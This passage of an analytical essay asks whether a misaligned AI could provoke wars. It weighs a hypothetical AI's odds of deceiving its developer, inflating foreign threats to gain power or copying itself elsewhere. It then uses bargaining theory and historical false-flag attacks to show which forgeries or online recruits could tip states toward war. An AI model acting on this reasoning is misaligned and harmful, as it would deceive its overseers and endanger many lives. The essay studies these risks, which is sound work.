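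The 85% figure probably overstates the case for the war plan, though. A system that its developer will replace within days has no time for a deception like U3's, which took weeks. War might also speed up the rival's development, since frightened governments would have another reason to fund better AI. A desperate AI has more reason to take quick measures, such as copying itself elsewhere, than to provoke a war.

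The last row allows for the many ways a plot can fail without being detected. It assumes that such a failure leaves the system no worse off than if it had waited. This assumption favors plotting over waiting, because even an unexplained false alarm could lead governments to tighten their checks.

Instead of waiting or provoking a war, a system could exaggerate a foreign threat to win more computing power and authority, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*. Suppose this gives it a 0.70 probability of success if nobody notices and 0.30 if somebody does, since exaggeration is easier to pass off as an honest mistake than a forged attack order. With a 15% chance of detection, the plan succeeds with probability 0.64, which is higher than for either waiting or the war plan with a 30% chance of detection. If numbers like these are at all realistic, people are more likely to meet an AI system that inflates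 threats than one that seeks a war, though too much exaggeration could still lead to one.

### Making a deal instead

A system might also bargain with people. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers a conflict in which AI systems fight humanity directly. Goldstein uses the bargaining model of war, in which fighting destroys some of what both sides want, so some peaceful division would leave both better off. For example, if each side has a 50% chance of winning and the war would destroy 20% of the resources at stake, each can expect 40% of the original total from fighting. Both would do better to split the resources evenly without a fight.

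Goldstein nevertheless sees a significant risk that bargaining would fail. The two sides may disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and the systems' inner workings are hard to interpret. Some people may assume that AI can only obey, and so see no need to offer it anything.

Humans and AI systems may also be unable to trust each other's promises. If AI systems keep getting stronger, they could later break an agreement they make now. The most important terms make this problem worse because they change the balance of power. Accepting an off switch would weaken an AI system, while gaining the right to improve itself would strengthen it. If fighting did start, the customary limits on war might not apply. Human armies have a reason to spare each other's civilians and cities because each side has its own to protect. AI may have neither, and its data centres may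 be inside human cities.

In the usual account of preventive war, the declining side attacks while it still can, and the rising side has good reason to wait. If AI as a whole is gaining power, a misaligned system should generally prefer delay. But an individual system may have less reason to wait, because its developer will probably replace it with something better, so it could be in decline even while AI in general advances.

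A deal is also harder to reach when the system's misalignment is still secret. To ask for terms, the system would have to reveal that its goals conflict with its developer's, and the developer might then shut it down. In the invented example, this would be much like having its plot detected. Bargaining is therefore more realistic for a system that people already know is misaligned and can't easily stop, such as the escaped systems in Veld's scenario, which settle for a share of outer space.

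Goldstein's remedies would make peace more attractive to AI systems or agreements easier to keep. They include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast those capabilities grow, and property and contract rights that would let AI systems trade with people. Goldstein also suggests political rights, or even a territory for AI systems somewhere such as Antarctica. Goldstein wrote about war between AI and humanity, but a credible offer of this kind would also weaken an AI system's motive for setting humans against each other. In the invented example, if the offer raised the value of patience from 0.60 to 0.75, the system would gain nothing even from an undetectable plot.

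Such rights could also help a system carry out a plot, because money and legal standing would make it easier to hire people and rent computers. The proposal is safest if the benefits depend on continued peace and people can withdraw them, but then the system would have less reason to trust the offer.

### Narrow goals and scruples

Some misaligned systems might have much narrower aims than the systems discussed so far, which plan far ahead and care about little except their own goals. In Musk's example, a system starts a war to raise the value of defence shares. If its task ends with the financial quarter, it gains nothing by waiting, and it may give no weight to the later destruction of its data centre. Such a system could be dangerous without any interest in taking over the world.

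Other systems might contribute to a war without aiming at one. Thorstad describes an AI agent whose trainers rewarded it for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and which learned to put a bucket over its head. An early-warning system could go wrong in a similar way. If its trainers penalised it heavily for missing an attack and only lightly for a false alarm, it might learn to raise the alarm constantly. In a crisis, each alarm could push a leader towards striking first.

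Thorstad doubts that more capable systems would misread their goals so crudely. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, the model refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. This is some evidence that language models understand the limits people normally take for granted. It is weaker evidence about how a model with real power would behave, and Thorstad acknowledges that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would have no reason to announce its plans.

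Many misaligned systems might have scruples as well as unwanted goals. A system could be willing to lie to its developer or steal computing time but unwilling to kill, just as a person might cheat on taxes but never consider robbing a bank. If the system in the invented example regards causing a war as a loss of 0.20, an undetectable plot is worth only 0.55 to it, so it would rather wait.

An aversion to killing offers less protection if the system believes that people will die whatever it does. Like the general in *Red Alert*, it could convince itself that a small war is justified to prevent a larger one. It might also exaggerate a threat, believing that nobody would act on the exaggeration.

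## What makes states fight, and what could a lie change?

A planted lie can start a war only if it changes something that the decision to fight depends on. Political scientists have fairly precise theories about what that might be, but most deal with states that mislead each other about themselves. The theories need adapting to cover a third party that deceives both sides.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) set out the bargaining model of war between states that Goldstein later applied to AI and humanity. War destroys some of what both sides want, so explaining a war requires identifying what stopped them from settling beforehand.

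### The bargaining range

If two states, A and B, fight over a territory worth 1, A wins all of it with probability p. War also inflicts losses of a on A and b on B, measured in the same units. A can expect p − a from fighting, so it will refuse any smaller share. B can expect 1 − p − b, so it will let A have at most p + b. Any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b is better for both sides than war, and these settlements make up the bargaining range.

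If A has a 60% chance of winning and each side's losses from fighting would be worth 0.1 of the territory's value, A needs at least 0.5 of the territory and B will concede up to 0.7. The width of this range equals the two sides' combined losses, here 0.2, so a war with greater losses leaves more room for a deal. Because losses are measured relative to the stakes, a state that cares intensely about the territory has small losses in this sense, even if many of its soldiers would die.

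The model assumes that the two sides can divide what they are fighting over and that neither likes to gamble. Some disputes seem to allow no compromise, such as the one over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon replies that governments can usually pay each other or bring other issues into the bargain. President McKinley, for example, looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid fighting over it. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, so it leaves out leaders who profit from a war while others bear the losses.

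The range can vanish when the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A believes its chance of winning is 0.8, while B puts A's chance at 0.5. A now insists on at least 0.7, but B will concede at most 0.6. No settlement satisfies both, because the gap between their estimates, 0.3, is larger than the total cost of war, 0.2.

Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, ordinary secrecy led the two sides to disagree about who would win, without any third party's involvement. Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while Japan's chief of staff estimated an even chance if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But it could not correct the Russians, because they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts and revealing the war plan would have ruined it.

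### Lies about strength

The table applies several lies to the first example, in which A's true chance is 0.6 and war would cost each side 0.1.

| What the lie makes people believe | Least A will accept | Most B will concede | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lie | 0.50 | 0.70 | Open |
| Both think A's chance is 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.90 | Open, but shifted towards A |
| Only B thinks A's chance is 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 | Wider |
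| Only A thinks A's chance is 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 | Gone |
| Both think war would cost each side only 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.62 | Much narrower |
| Both think A's chance is 0.75 if A strikes first and 0.45 if B does | 0.65 | 0.55 | Gone |

If both sides believe the same lie about A's overall chance of winning, the range of deals they both prefer to war moves but stays as wide as before. B may have to give up territory, but Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that in the standard model B would rather concede than fight, however much A demands, as long as both sides believe the same things. The deal saves whatever the war would have destroyed. But lies about the cost of war or the advantage of striking first can narrow or close the range even when both sides believe them.

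Exaggerating an enemy's strength makes peace easier, because the frightened side will concede more. A lie is more dangerous when it flatters a government and makes it too confident. Forged evidence that makes an enemy look powerful and menacing can therefore provoke war only by suggesting that the enemy is about to strike or will soon be much stronger.

Lies about strength also have less effect when war would be very destructive. If fighting would do each side damage worth more than half of what is at stake, there are still settlements both prefer to war, even when both are certain they would win. Two nuclear-armed states in a dispute over an island would each lose far more than that. False reports about which of them would win would therefore do little to make them fight.

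### Lies about resolve

A government can also misjudge how much its rival would endure to avoid giving way. In *Testing War in the Error Term*, Coletta and Gartzke (2003) worked through a case in which two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would cost A 20. A makes one demand, which B either accepts or answers with war. A knows only that B's cost of war is equally likely to be any figure from zero to some maximum. A bigger demand brings A more if B accepts it but makes B more likely to fight. A's best demand is 40 plus half of B's maximum cost.

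If the maximum for B's costs is 30, A demands 55 and the chance of war is one in six. If a forger persuades A that B's costs could be as high as 50, when the true maximum is still 30, A demands 65. B then fights whenever its costs are below 15, which happens half the time. The lie triples the risk of war by making B look more willing to back down, even though A would still prefer a deal.

B can't correct the mistake just by announcing that it will fight, because a bluffing state would make the same announcement. On 21 July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect. Germany's foreign secretary had written three days earlier that there was sure to be "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

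A stolen document avoids much of this suspicion, since a government has little reason to bluff in a message it expects to stay secret. A forged cable in which Russian ministers admitted they were bluffing would have seemed to confirm what Berlin already half believed. Russia could have replied with more statements, which Berlin would have discounted, or mobilised its army. Fearon explains that acts such as mobilisation are more believable because a less determined state might not risk them. Such acts can also cause the war they are meant to prevent.

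Forged evidence of an atrocity may make people value punishing the enemy for its own sake, even though it gives a government no information about who would win. In the model, this lowers the cost of war. If people are angry enough to find fighting attractive in itself, the cost becomes negative, and there may be no settlement that both sides prefer to war. Fearon assumes that states do not enjoy fighting, so his model is little help in judging how often this happens.

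### Lies about striking first and about the future

In the last row of the table, the two governments agree about their relative strength. But each does better if it attacks first, so any peaceful division has to give both of them enough to forgo that advantage. When the advantage is larger than the total harm war would do to them, no division can give both enough. They would still prefer some settlements to war, but neither could trust the other to keep to one.

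Fearon doubts that many wars start in quite this way. European leaders in 1914 greatly overrated the advantage of attacking first, yet they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. More plausibly, the advantage narrows the range and makes other problems more dangerous. If striking first moved the odds by only 0.05 in either direction, the range in the example would shrink from 0.2 to 0.1, and a disagreement about strength half as large would be enough to close it. A forger could therefore combine two modest lies, such as giving a state a false report that its enemy's radar is down and an inflated estimate of its own missiles. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, likewise found that some crises remain stable despite a first-strike advantage, because stability depends on several factors.

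Expected changes in power create a similar but longer-term problem, which political scientists call a commitment problem. A rising state can promise to be generous once it is strong, but no authority can make it keep that promise, so the declining state may choose preventive war.

Powell derives a simple condition for it. Let d be the fraction of the disputed territory's value that war would destroy, and D the expected rise in the rival's chance of winning. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining one prefers to fight now when D(1 − d) > d, meaning that it would lose more by letting its position decline than by fighting. If war destroys a fifth of the value, the rival's chance has to rise by more than 25 percentage points. The declining state would therefore accept a rise from 50% to 70%, but would rather fight now than accept a rise from 50% to 80%.

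False evidence of a secret weapons programme could push that estimate past the threshold. A state that really is rising can offer concessions or give up some of the sources of its new strength, but a falsely accused state has no such sources to give up and may not know why its neighbour is alarmed. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5's warnings about Chinese weapons are partly a lie about future power, so by this logic they risk a war that the story's AI systems do not want. The weakness of such a lie is that a threat a year away gives inspectors and spies months to look for it.

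Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, doubts that commitment problems cause many wars. He argues that if only victory can remove the fear of a rival's future strength, the fighting has to go on until one side collapses. States can foresee this, so they have every reason to find a bargain first. Fearon had quoted the historian A. J. P. Taylor's contrary judgment that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Gartzke adds that when states are unsure about the future, preventive war is a form of war caused by uncertainty. A planted lie about future power would fit that description, because it would make the two sides' forecasts differ.

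Powell's reading of 1939 suggests that a forger might also provoke a war by making an ordinary rival look as insatiable as Hitler. Britain made concession after concession while it was unsure what Hitler wanted, and went to war after it became more confident that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. Britain moved towards war because its information improved, but a false belief about a rival might lead a state to the same decision.

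### Spirals

Each lie described so far has its effect in one step. In a spiral like the one in Clymer's story, a small lie's effect can grow as the two sides react to each other.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that many of the things a state does to protect itself make its neighbours less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same ships could seize German colonies and trade. This can alarm both sides even if neither wants a war.

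The same forged report would be far more dangerous in one capital than in another, depending on how much each state would suffer if it trusted its rival and was wrong. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor on the Continent had shown its intentions. Austria had strong neighbours and might have been in grave danger by then, so it reacted to much smaller signs. Like the missile forces Schelling described, a country that can survive a first strike can wait for clearer evidence.

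Fearon finds the usual account of spirals incomplete because it doesn't explain why two governments that only want safety don't tell each other so and stop. They may fail because each has reasons to hide its plans and because assurances are easy to fake. A third party can make this harder by continuing to lie and by discrediting their reassurances, for example by leaking a forged memo that describes a troop withdrawal as a trick.

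Each government may also know that it did nothing wrong. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2018), a state that deliberately bullies another at least understands why its victim is angry, which can slow a spiral. When a forger has invented the original offence, neither side understands why the other is angry. Each sees an unprovoked threat and concludes that the other must be hostile.

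A false signal is therefore most likely to feed a spiral when the recipient already suspects the sender, has little time to wait, and can protect itself only by doing something that looks like preparation for an attack. Moving bombers closer to the border looks like such preparation, but hiding one's own command posts mostly does not.

Reassurance can end a spiral if a state planning an attack would be unwilling to offer it. Pulling tanks back from a border is therefore more convincing than a speech. The political scientist Charles Glaser has argued that self-interested states can often gain security through such restraint, because buying defensive weapons or accepting arms limits gives a rival evidence that a state is not greedy.

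But reassurance only works if the rival is frightened. Jervis set the spiral model beside a deterrence model, and other course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2017) describe the two as opposites. In the spiral model, a government gets tough in the hope of obedience and provokes a fight, while in the deterrence model it makes concessions in the hope of good behaviour and encourages an aggressor. A deceiver could do a lot of harm by making a frightened state look greedy, because the deceived government would then reject reassurance when it could have worked.

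### Does fear feed on itself?

Fear of a surprise attack seems even easier to provoke than an arms race. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to. The argument dates from Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), which examined whether fully rational opponents could frighten each other into a war in this way.

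Schelling gave peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0, and being caught by surprise −0.5. Each side also has some probability of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and both know these probabilities. Both hold back if each probability is below 50% and attack if each is above it. For example, restraint is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4 when each probability is 20%, but restraint is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1 when each is 80%.

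In this version, the layers of "he thinks that I think" add nothing, which might have surprised Schelling. Below the threshold, each side can see that the other has no reason to strike, so the fear doesn't build. Above it, the first layer is already enough reason to strike. A lie that raises a government's estimate from 45% to 55% would therefore lead it to strike, while one that raises it from 10% to 40% would have no effect.

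Fear does compound if people act from nerves instead of calculation. The householder's hand shakes, and the burglar sees it and tenses, which frightens the householder more. Schelling found that an unreliable warning system can have the same effect on calm, rational governments. A radar operator can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. When an attack seems more likely, it makes sense to demand less evidence before responding, but this raises the chance of attacking by mistake. The other side notices and demands less evidence too.

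As an invented example of how this could magnify a lie, suppose a forged report raises the chance that A will attack by mistake by 2 percentage points. If each side responds to any rise in the other's risk with a rise half as large, the two sides' increases eventually add up to 4 points. If each responds with a rise larger than the one it sees, the process doesn't settle down. The forger doesn't have to convince anyone that an attack has begun, because making both sides jumpy is enough to raise the chance that one of them will mistake something harmless for an attack.

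The same analysis suggests that a state can be safer if its enemy can see that it is unable to launch a surprise attack, because the enemy then has less to fear and less reason to strike. Schelling even recommends paying to improve the enemy's warning system, and compares this to one business partner buying the other a padlock for their shared vault.

### Provocations that did not lead to war

Theories of this kind can make war seem easier to start than it is. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that leaders start wars deliberately, usually when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, is more willing to blame mistakes but warns against assuming that a mistake made before a war caused it. British and French leaders badly misread Hitler in the 1930s, but Jervis argues that they would have fought sooner if they had understood him. Scholars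 also study wars more than periods of peace, so nobody knows how many equally bad mistakes did not lead to war.

Governments have tolerated serious provocations without going to war. Japanese aircraft sank the American gunboat *Panay* on the Yangtze in December 1937, and the United States accepted Japan's apology and compensation. In January 1968 North Korea captured the American intelligence ship *Pueblo*, killing one sailor and holding 82 others for 11 months. The United States, already at war in Vietnam, negotiated their release. In March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean corvette *Cheonan* and killed 46 sailors. Investigators took nearly two months to conclude that a North Korean torpedo was responsible, and North Korea denied it. South Korea then cut off most trade with the North but did not retaliate with force.

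These incidents involved real ships and real deaths, so a forged incident of the same size would probably not have started a war either. Under the bargaining model, the attacks may have failed to start wars because none of them changed anyone's view of who would win, and in each case a war would have done far more harm than the attack. South Korea also had time to investigate the sinking of the *Cheonan*, because nothing about it suggested that a larger attack would follow within the hour. To deny a government that time, a deceiver would also have to fake signs of an imminent larger attack. However, the three cases are a weak guide to how often provocations fail, since they are well known because no war followed.

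The International Crisis Behavior project covers a broader sample of several hundred international crises since the end of the First World War, most of which stopped short of full-scale war. The share that did reach it somewhat overstates how often a crisis turns into a war, because the project also counts crises that arose during wars already under way.

### Trying often

Most crises end peacefully, but knowing this doesn't help a government predict which ones will. Gartzke argues that researchers may get good at predicting crises but will do little better than chance at predicting which of them become wars. If both sides know a fact, such as the size of an army, it affects the terms they agree on and so gives them no reason to fight, while a fact that neither side knows can't influence their decisions. That leaves the errors each side makes in guessing how far the other will go, which are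 unpredictable if the guesses are right on average. Gartzke compares a government to an archer who aims as well as possible and still can't put every arrow in the same spot.

Gartzke's original proof seemed to give a 50% chance of war once the conditions for it were in place. Coletta and Gartzke later corrected this. Luck still plays a part, but the chance of war depends on what it would cost each side, as in their example above, and researchers can rarely measure those costs.

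Even if each deception is unlikely to start a war, many attempts make it more likely that at least one will. If each of 20 deceptions had an independent 5% chance of starting a war, at least one would succeed about 64% of the time. At 1% each, the figure is about 18%. An AI system that could plant false reports in many disputes with little effort would not need to know which dispute was close to war. However, it would have much less control over which war started, or when. A system that needed the United States and China to fight each other by a certain month could not use 20 chances spread over the world's border disputes.

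The attempts would not be independent either. Gartzke notes that poker players caught in one great deception can't repeat it, because the others adjust. Governments that had exposed several forgeries might also begin to doubt real evidence that a rival was prepared to fight, and so make demands they would otherwise have avoided.

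## Have staged attacks started wars?

Several wars began within days of a staged attack, whereas the real attacks on the *Panay*, the *Pueblo* and the *Cheonan* did not lead to war. Usually the country that went to war had staged the attack itself, so the people who chose war already knew the truth. A misaligned AI trying to provoke a war would have a harder task, because it would have to fool the people who make the decision.

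Successful pretexts for war are poor evidence that third-party provocations work. A pretext can be crude because it only has to justify a war that a government has already decided on. In a third-party provocation, an outsider stages an incident to convince a government that would otherwise have stayed at peace that an enemy has attacked it. The incident has to fool officials who can examine the evidence and may badly want to avoid a war.

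### Pretexts

Much of what historians know about the attack at Gleiwitz in 1939 comes from Alfred Naujocks, the SS officer who led it. He described his orders in an affidavit, which is in the Nuremberg trial transcript reproduced by the history website PHDN (1945). Around 10 August, Reinhard Heydrich, head of the security police, told him to simulate a Polish attack on a German radio station near the border and hold the station long enough for a Polish speaker to broadcast a call to fight the Germans. Heydrich wanted "actual proof" of Polish attacks to show the foreign press, and expected Germany to invade Poland within days.

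Naujocks waited in Gleiwitz for two weeks. At noon on 31 August Heydrich telephoned the code word for an attack at eight that evening. The Gestapo supplied a victim, Franciszek Honiok, a local farmer known for his Polish sympathies, and left his body at the radio station as evidence of a Polish attack. Germany invaded Poland the next morning.

Hitler had decided to invade Poland long before the staged attack. In May he told his generals that an invasion was unavoidable and that the quarrel over Danzig was only a pretext, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Die Ansprache Hitlers vor den Oberbefehlshabern (22. August 1939)*. On 22 August he promised his commanders a propaganda reason for the war, "never mind whether it be plausible or not", according to the notes that PHDN reproduces. Germany brought American correspondents to the scene but let no neutral party investigate.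 Many people abroad doubted the story, and Britain and France declared war on 3 September.

The Soviet Union staged a similar incident that November. Seven shells landed near the Soviet border village of Mainila. Moscow blamed Finland and claimed that soldiers had died. Finnish observers had recorded the explosions about 800 metres inside Soviet territory. Finland's guns could not have fired the shells, because its commander had pulled them out of range to prevent such an incident. The Soviet army had already held war games in which a clash at Mainila started a war.

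Finland proposed a neutral investigation. The Soviet Union refused, broke off relations and invaded four days after the shelling. Decades later, a Russian historian found that Soviet units in the area had reported no casualties at the time.

Finland had good evidence about the shelling of Mainila within hours, but it made no difference because the Soviet government, which received the evidence, had fired the shells. Such evidence could be much more useful if a third party had staged the attack. If an outsider had shelled Mainila and the Soviet Union had wanted peace, both governments would have had a reason to accept an investigation.

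### Mukden

The Mukden incident of 1931 fits the definition of a pretext less well, because the officers who staged it acted without their government's approval. Colonel Seishirō Itagaki and Lieutenant Colonel Kanji Ishiwara belonged to the Kwantung Army, the Japanese force that guarded a railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China. They wanted Japan to seize the region and had hoped to provoke Chinese troops into a clash. When the war minister sent a general to restrain the Kwantung Army, they decided to stage an attack instead.

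On the night of 18 September a lieutenant set off a small charge beside the track, 800 metres from a Chinese barracks. It damaged about a metre and a half of rail, and a train passed over the spot minutes later. The Kwantung Army blamed the Chinese and attacked the barracks, and by the next evening it held the city. Its commander was appalled that his officers had acted without permission, but Ishiwara talked him into approving. Within five months the army had overrun Manchuria's main cities.

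The incident changed Japanese policy, though historians disagree about how much. Sadako Ogata emphasised how far the officers defied Tokyo, while James Crowley argued that civilian leaders shared the officers' broad aims. If Crowley is right, the officers may mainly have changed when and how Japan pursued those aims.

The League of Nations sent a commission under Lord Lytton, which reported more than a year after the explosion. It rejected Japan's claim of self-defence but did not say who had set the charge. Japan left the League and kept Manchuria until 1945. Investigations after the war confirmed that Japanese officers had planted the bomb.

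The troops probably mattered more than the explosion. Itagaki and Ishiwara did not have to convince Tokyo that Chinese soldiers had sabotaged the railway, because they could start the fighting before anyone stopped them. An AI system that controls weapons might also be able to start fighting this way, but one that only gives advice could not.

### Outsiders who tried to move a government

The Lavon affair of 1954 is a clearer case of an outsider trying to change another government's policy, although it was not meant to start a war. Britain was negotiating to withdraw its troops from Egypt's Suez Canal zone. Israeli military intelligence feared that Egypt would become bolder once they left, so it had a cell of Egyptian Jews plant small bombs at a post office, American libraries and a British-owned theatre. The planners expected suspicion to fall on the Muslim Brotherhood, Communists or other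 Egyptians, and hoped that the apparent disorder would persuade Britain to stay.

The bombs did little damage and injured nobody. One ignited early in the pocket of a cell member, Philip Natanson, outside a cinema. A fire engine was already waiting there, perhaps because the Israeli handler had betrayed the cell. Police searched Natanson's flat and found the names of accomplices, and Egypt hanged two members of the cell. The bombings did not stop Britain from agreeing to withdraw, and the affair damaged Israel's relations with Britain and the United States. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the operation until 2005.

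This failure shows the danger of using people, who can be caught or change sides. An AI system that hired helpers would run the same risk, though the helpers might not know who had hired them.

The bombing of Kassa may have been a provocation that worked. On 26 June 1941, four days after Germany invaded the Soviet Union, three unidentified aircraft bombed the city, then in Hungary and now Košice, Slovakia. Hungary declared war on the Soviet Union the next day.

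The Hungarian government had been reluctant to fight. Rubicon's *Hungary must stay out* recounts that on 14 June the army's chief of staff, Henrik Werth, urged the government to volunteer for the coming war, and the cabinet declined. On 23 June Hungary broke off relations with Moscow but again chose not to declare war. That day the Soviet foreign minister offered to support Hungary's claims to Romanian territory if it stayed neutral. The prime minister, László Bárdossy, did not tell his ministers about the offer.

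News of the bombing reached Budapest at 1:45 pm on 26 June, with a report that some bomb fragments had Russian writing on them. By about two o'clock Werth and the defence minister were insisting to the head of state, Miklós Horthy, that the Soviets were responsible. Horthy ordered air strikes in return. A former prime minister, István Bethlen, wrote to him that the bombing was probably an accident, but Horthy did not read the letter until after the declaration of war. The commander of Kassa's airfield later said that he had recognised the bombers as German and that his superiors had told him to keep quiet, but his written report has never turned up.

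Historians still dispute who sent the aircraft. Rubicon treats the raid as Soviet. Many others think Soviet crews mistook Kassa for Prešov, a nearby city in Slovakia, which had just joined the German side. *Analysis of the bombing of Kassa (Košice) based on Slovak archival sources* (2023) considers this unlikely, because Soviet bombers looking for Slovak targets would probably have come back, and Slovak records show no Soviet bombing or airspace violations in June or July. The study concludes that the attackers must have known what they were hitting, but it does not identify them. However, a single stray flight could have gone unrecorded.

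Germany is another suspect, but Hitler had not asked for Hungary's help and did not particularly want it. The culprits might also have been Hungarian. In 1938 a staff officer had planned to paint Hungarian aircraft in Czechoslovak colours and bomb a Hungarian town, and the historian Thomas Sakmyster suspects that officers revived the idea in 1941. If so, Kassa would resemble Mukden, where officers staged an attack on their own side, more than an outsider's plot.

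Borsányi, in *Die neueren östlichen Veröffentlichungen und westlichen Erkenntnisse über den »Casus Belli«*, left the bombers' nationality open and stressed the army's pressure on the government. Ölvedi, in *Kassa bombázása*, blamed the regime's hatred of the Soviet Union and its fear of losing Hitler's trust, and denied that chance or German threats had forced Hungary to fight. Ölvedi was writing in Communist Hungary, where historians had good reason to blame the old regime, but other evidence supports part of his argument. German aircraft bombed neutral Dublin in 1941, and American aircraft later bombed Swiss towns by mistake, yet Ireland and Switzerland stayed neutral. As the historian Ignác Romsics points out, their governments were not looking for a reason to enter the war.

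Whoever sent the aircraft, the Kassa attack shows that a provocation may lead to war with little proof of who was responsible. Horthy went to war even though nobody had established who was behind the attack, because the men who brought him the news had been arguing for that war for weeks. A plotter outside Hungary would have needed those men almost as much as the bombers.

### Blame added afterwards

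A real attack can also be blamed on the wrong people. In May 1972 an anonymous caller led Italian military police, the carabinieri, to an abandoned car near the village of Peteano. The car exploded and killed three of them. Investigators pursued left-wing militants and then a group of local criminals, whom the courts acquitted. In 1984 a neo-fascist, Vincenzo Vinciguerra, confessed. Courts later convicted carabinieri officers of misleading the investigation.

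Vinciguerra maintained that he had meant to attack the state, not to frame the left. If so, the people who handled the evidence put the false blame on the left. That blame lasted for years, and nobody had to stage a second attack to sustain it. The Peteano bombing did not start a civil war, so it is evidence of how long false blame can last, not of whether it leads to fighting.

### Plans that leaders refused or rivals exposed

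In March 1962 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the defence secretary Operation Northwoods, a list of possible pretexts for invading Cuba. They suggested blowing up an American ship at Guantánamo Bay and blaming Cuba, or staging a terror campaign in Miami. In the most elaborate proposal, an airliner full of passengers with false identities would land in secret while a pilotless copy flew on towards Cuba. The copy would broadcast a distress call and then explode.

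President Kennedy told the chairman of the Joint Chiefs that month that he was not considering the use of American forces in Cuba, and nobody carried out the plan. Like the officers at Mukden, the generals wanted a war their government had not chosen, but unlike them, the generals asked for permission. The documents stayed secret until 1997.

On 3 February 2022, the United States tried to disrupt an alleged Russian plan by making it public. American officials said Russia was preparing a video of a fake Ukrainian attack, with corpses, actors playing mourners and wrecked equipment. Russia denied it. When a reporter asked for evidence, the State Department's spokesman would not provide any, saying the government had to protect its sources.

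No video matching the description appeared. Russia may have dropped the plan because of the publicity, or may never have intended to go ahead. Other apparent fabrications did appear. On 18 February Russian-backed leaders in eastern Ukraine released urgent video appeals for civilians to evacuate, but data in the files showed that the leaders had recorded them two days earlier. Russia invaded on 24 February.

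The American warning did not prevent the war, because Russia's decision did not depend on the video. It probably made Western governments and journalists quicker to doubt Russian accounts. Disclosure could achieve more against a third-party provocation, where the deceived government would be fighting because it believed the deception. But somebody has to discover the plot in time, and the government being deceived has to trust the warning. A warning from the rival being framed would sound like an excuse prepared in advance.

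### What could an author without troops stage?

An AI system without a state's support could not have fired the shells at Mainila. The table separates the physical actions each plot required from the parts that a system working only through computer networks might have supplied.

| Case | People and equipment | What a network-only author might supply |
|---|---|---|
| Gleiwitz | Armed men, a radio station and a body | The speech, in a synthetic voice |
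| Mainila | Artillery | False reports of shelling and deaths |
| Mukden | A lieutenant with explosives, and an army ready to move | A false report of sabotage |
| Lavon affair | Trained agents and homemade bombs | False claims of responsibility |
| Kassa | Three bombers | A false identification of the aircraft |
| Northwoods | Ships, airliners and a pilotless aircraft | Passenger records and the distress call |
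| Alleged Russian video | Corpses, actors and wreckage | The whole video |

In most rows of the table, the AI system could supply the story of an attack but not the physical damage. Officials can check a report of a bombed barracks by calling the barracks, so a story without any damage is useful mainly when they have no time to call or cannot get through.

Cyberattacks are the main exception, because the attacker doesn't need to be physically present. In February 2018 malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Its makers had planted traces that pointed to North Korean hackers, but within weeks researchers showed that one of the most important was forged. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Disrupting a sporting event was never likely to start a war, and researchers had weeks to expose the false flag. They would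 have much less time after an attack on missile-warning systems.

An AI system could also plausibly recruit people online to carry out an attack. In 2025 a British court jailed Dylan Earl for organising an arson attack on a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, had recruited him over the messaging app Telegram. A recruit who had never met the employer could not easily tell that it was a machine. But police caught Earl and his accomplices, and a government would consider war only after a much more serious attack than a warehouse fire.

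The easiest way to provoke a war may be to wait for a real accident and give a false explanation for it. When the American battleship *Maine* blew up in Havana harbour in February 1898, a naval inquiry blamed a mine, and many Americans blamed Spain. The two countries were at war by late April. A study led by Admiral Hyman Rickover in 1976 found that a fire in a coal bunker had probably caused the explosion. No plotter was needed, but one could have strengthened the case against Spain without touching the ship. An AI system that summarised intelligence for a government could do something similar just by making one explanation look more certain than it was.

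### What the record leaves out

The known staged attacks that preceded wars mostly served people who already wanted to fight. This may be partly because those are the cases that come to light. Naujocks testified because Germany had lost the war and he was a prisoner. An outsider who set two countries against each other would have good reason to stay silent, and they would go on blaming each other.

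Suppose, for illustration, that outsiders had staged 20 attacks to start wars and that four had succeeded. If historians uncovered 80% of the failures but only 25% of the successes, they would know of about 13 failures and one success. The success rate would appear to be about 7%, when it was 20%.

Plotters who give up before acting leave little evidence, which can bias the record in the other direction. Northwoods, for example, stayed secret for 35 years even though it was never carried out. Counting every abandoned plan would make success look rarer. Nobody knows which of the two effects is larger.

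If a staged attack started a war and was never exposed, it should still have left a trace, because leaders usually give reasons for going to war. Historians can look for wars that a government justified by citing an attack nobody has convincingly explained. The bombing of Kassa was such an attack, but even if an outsider sent the bombers, the raid brought Hungary into a war that Germany had started four days earlier.

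## Have forged documents and false messages moved states toward war?

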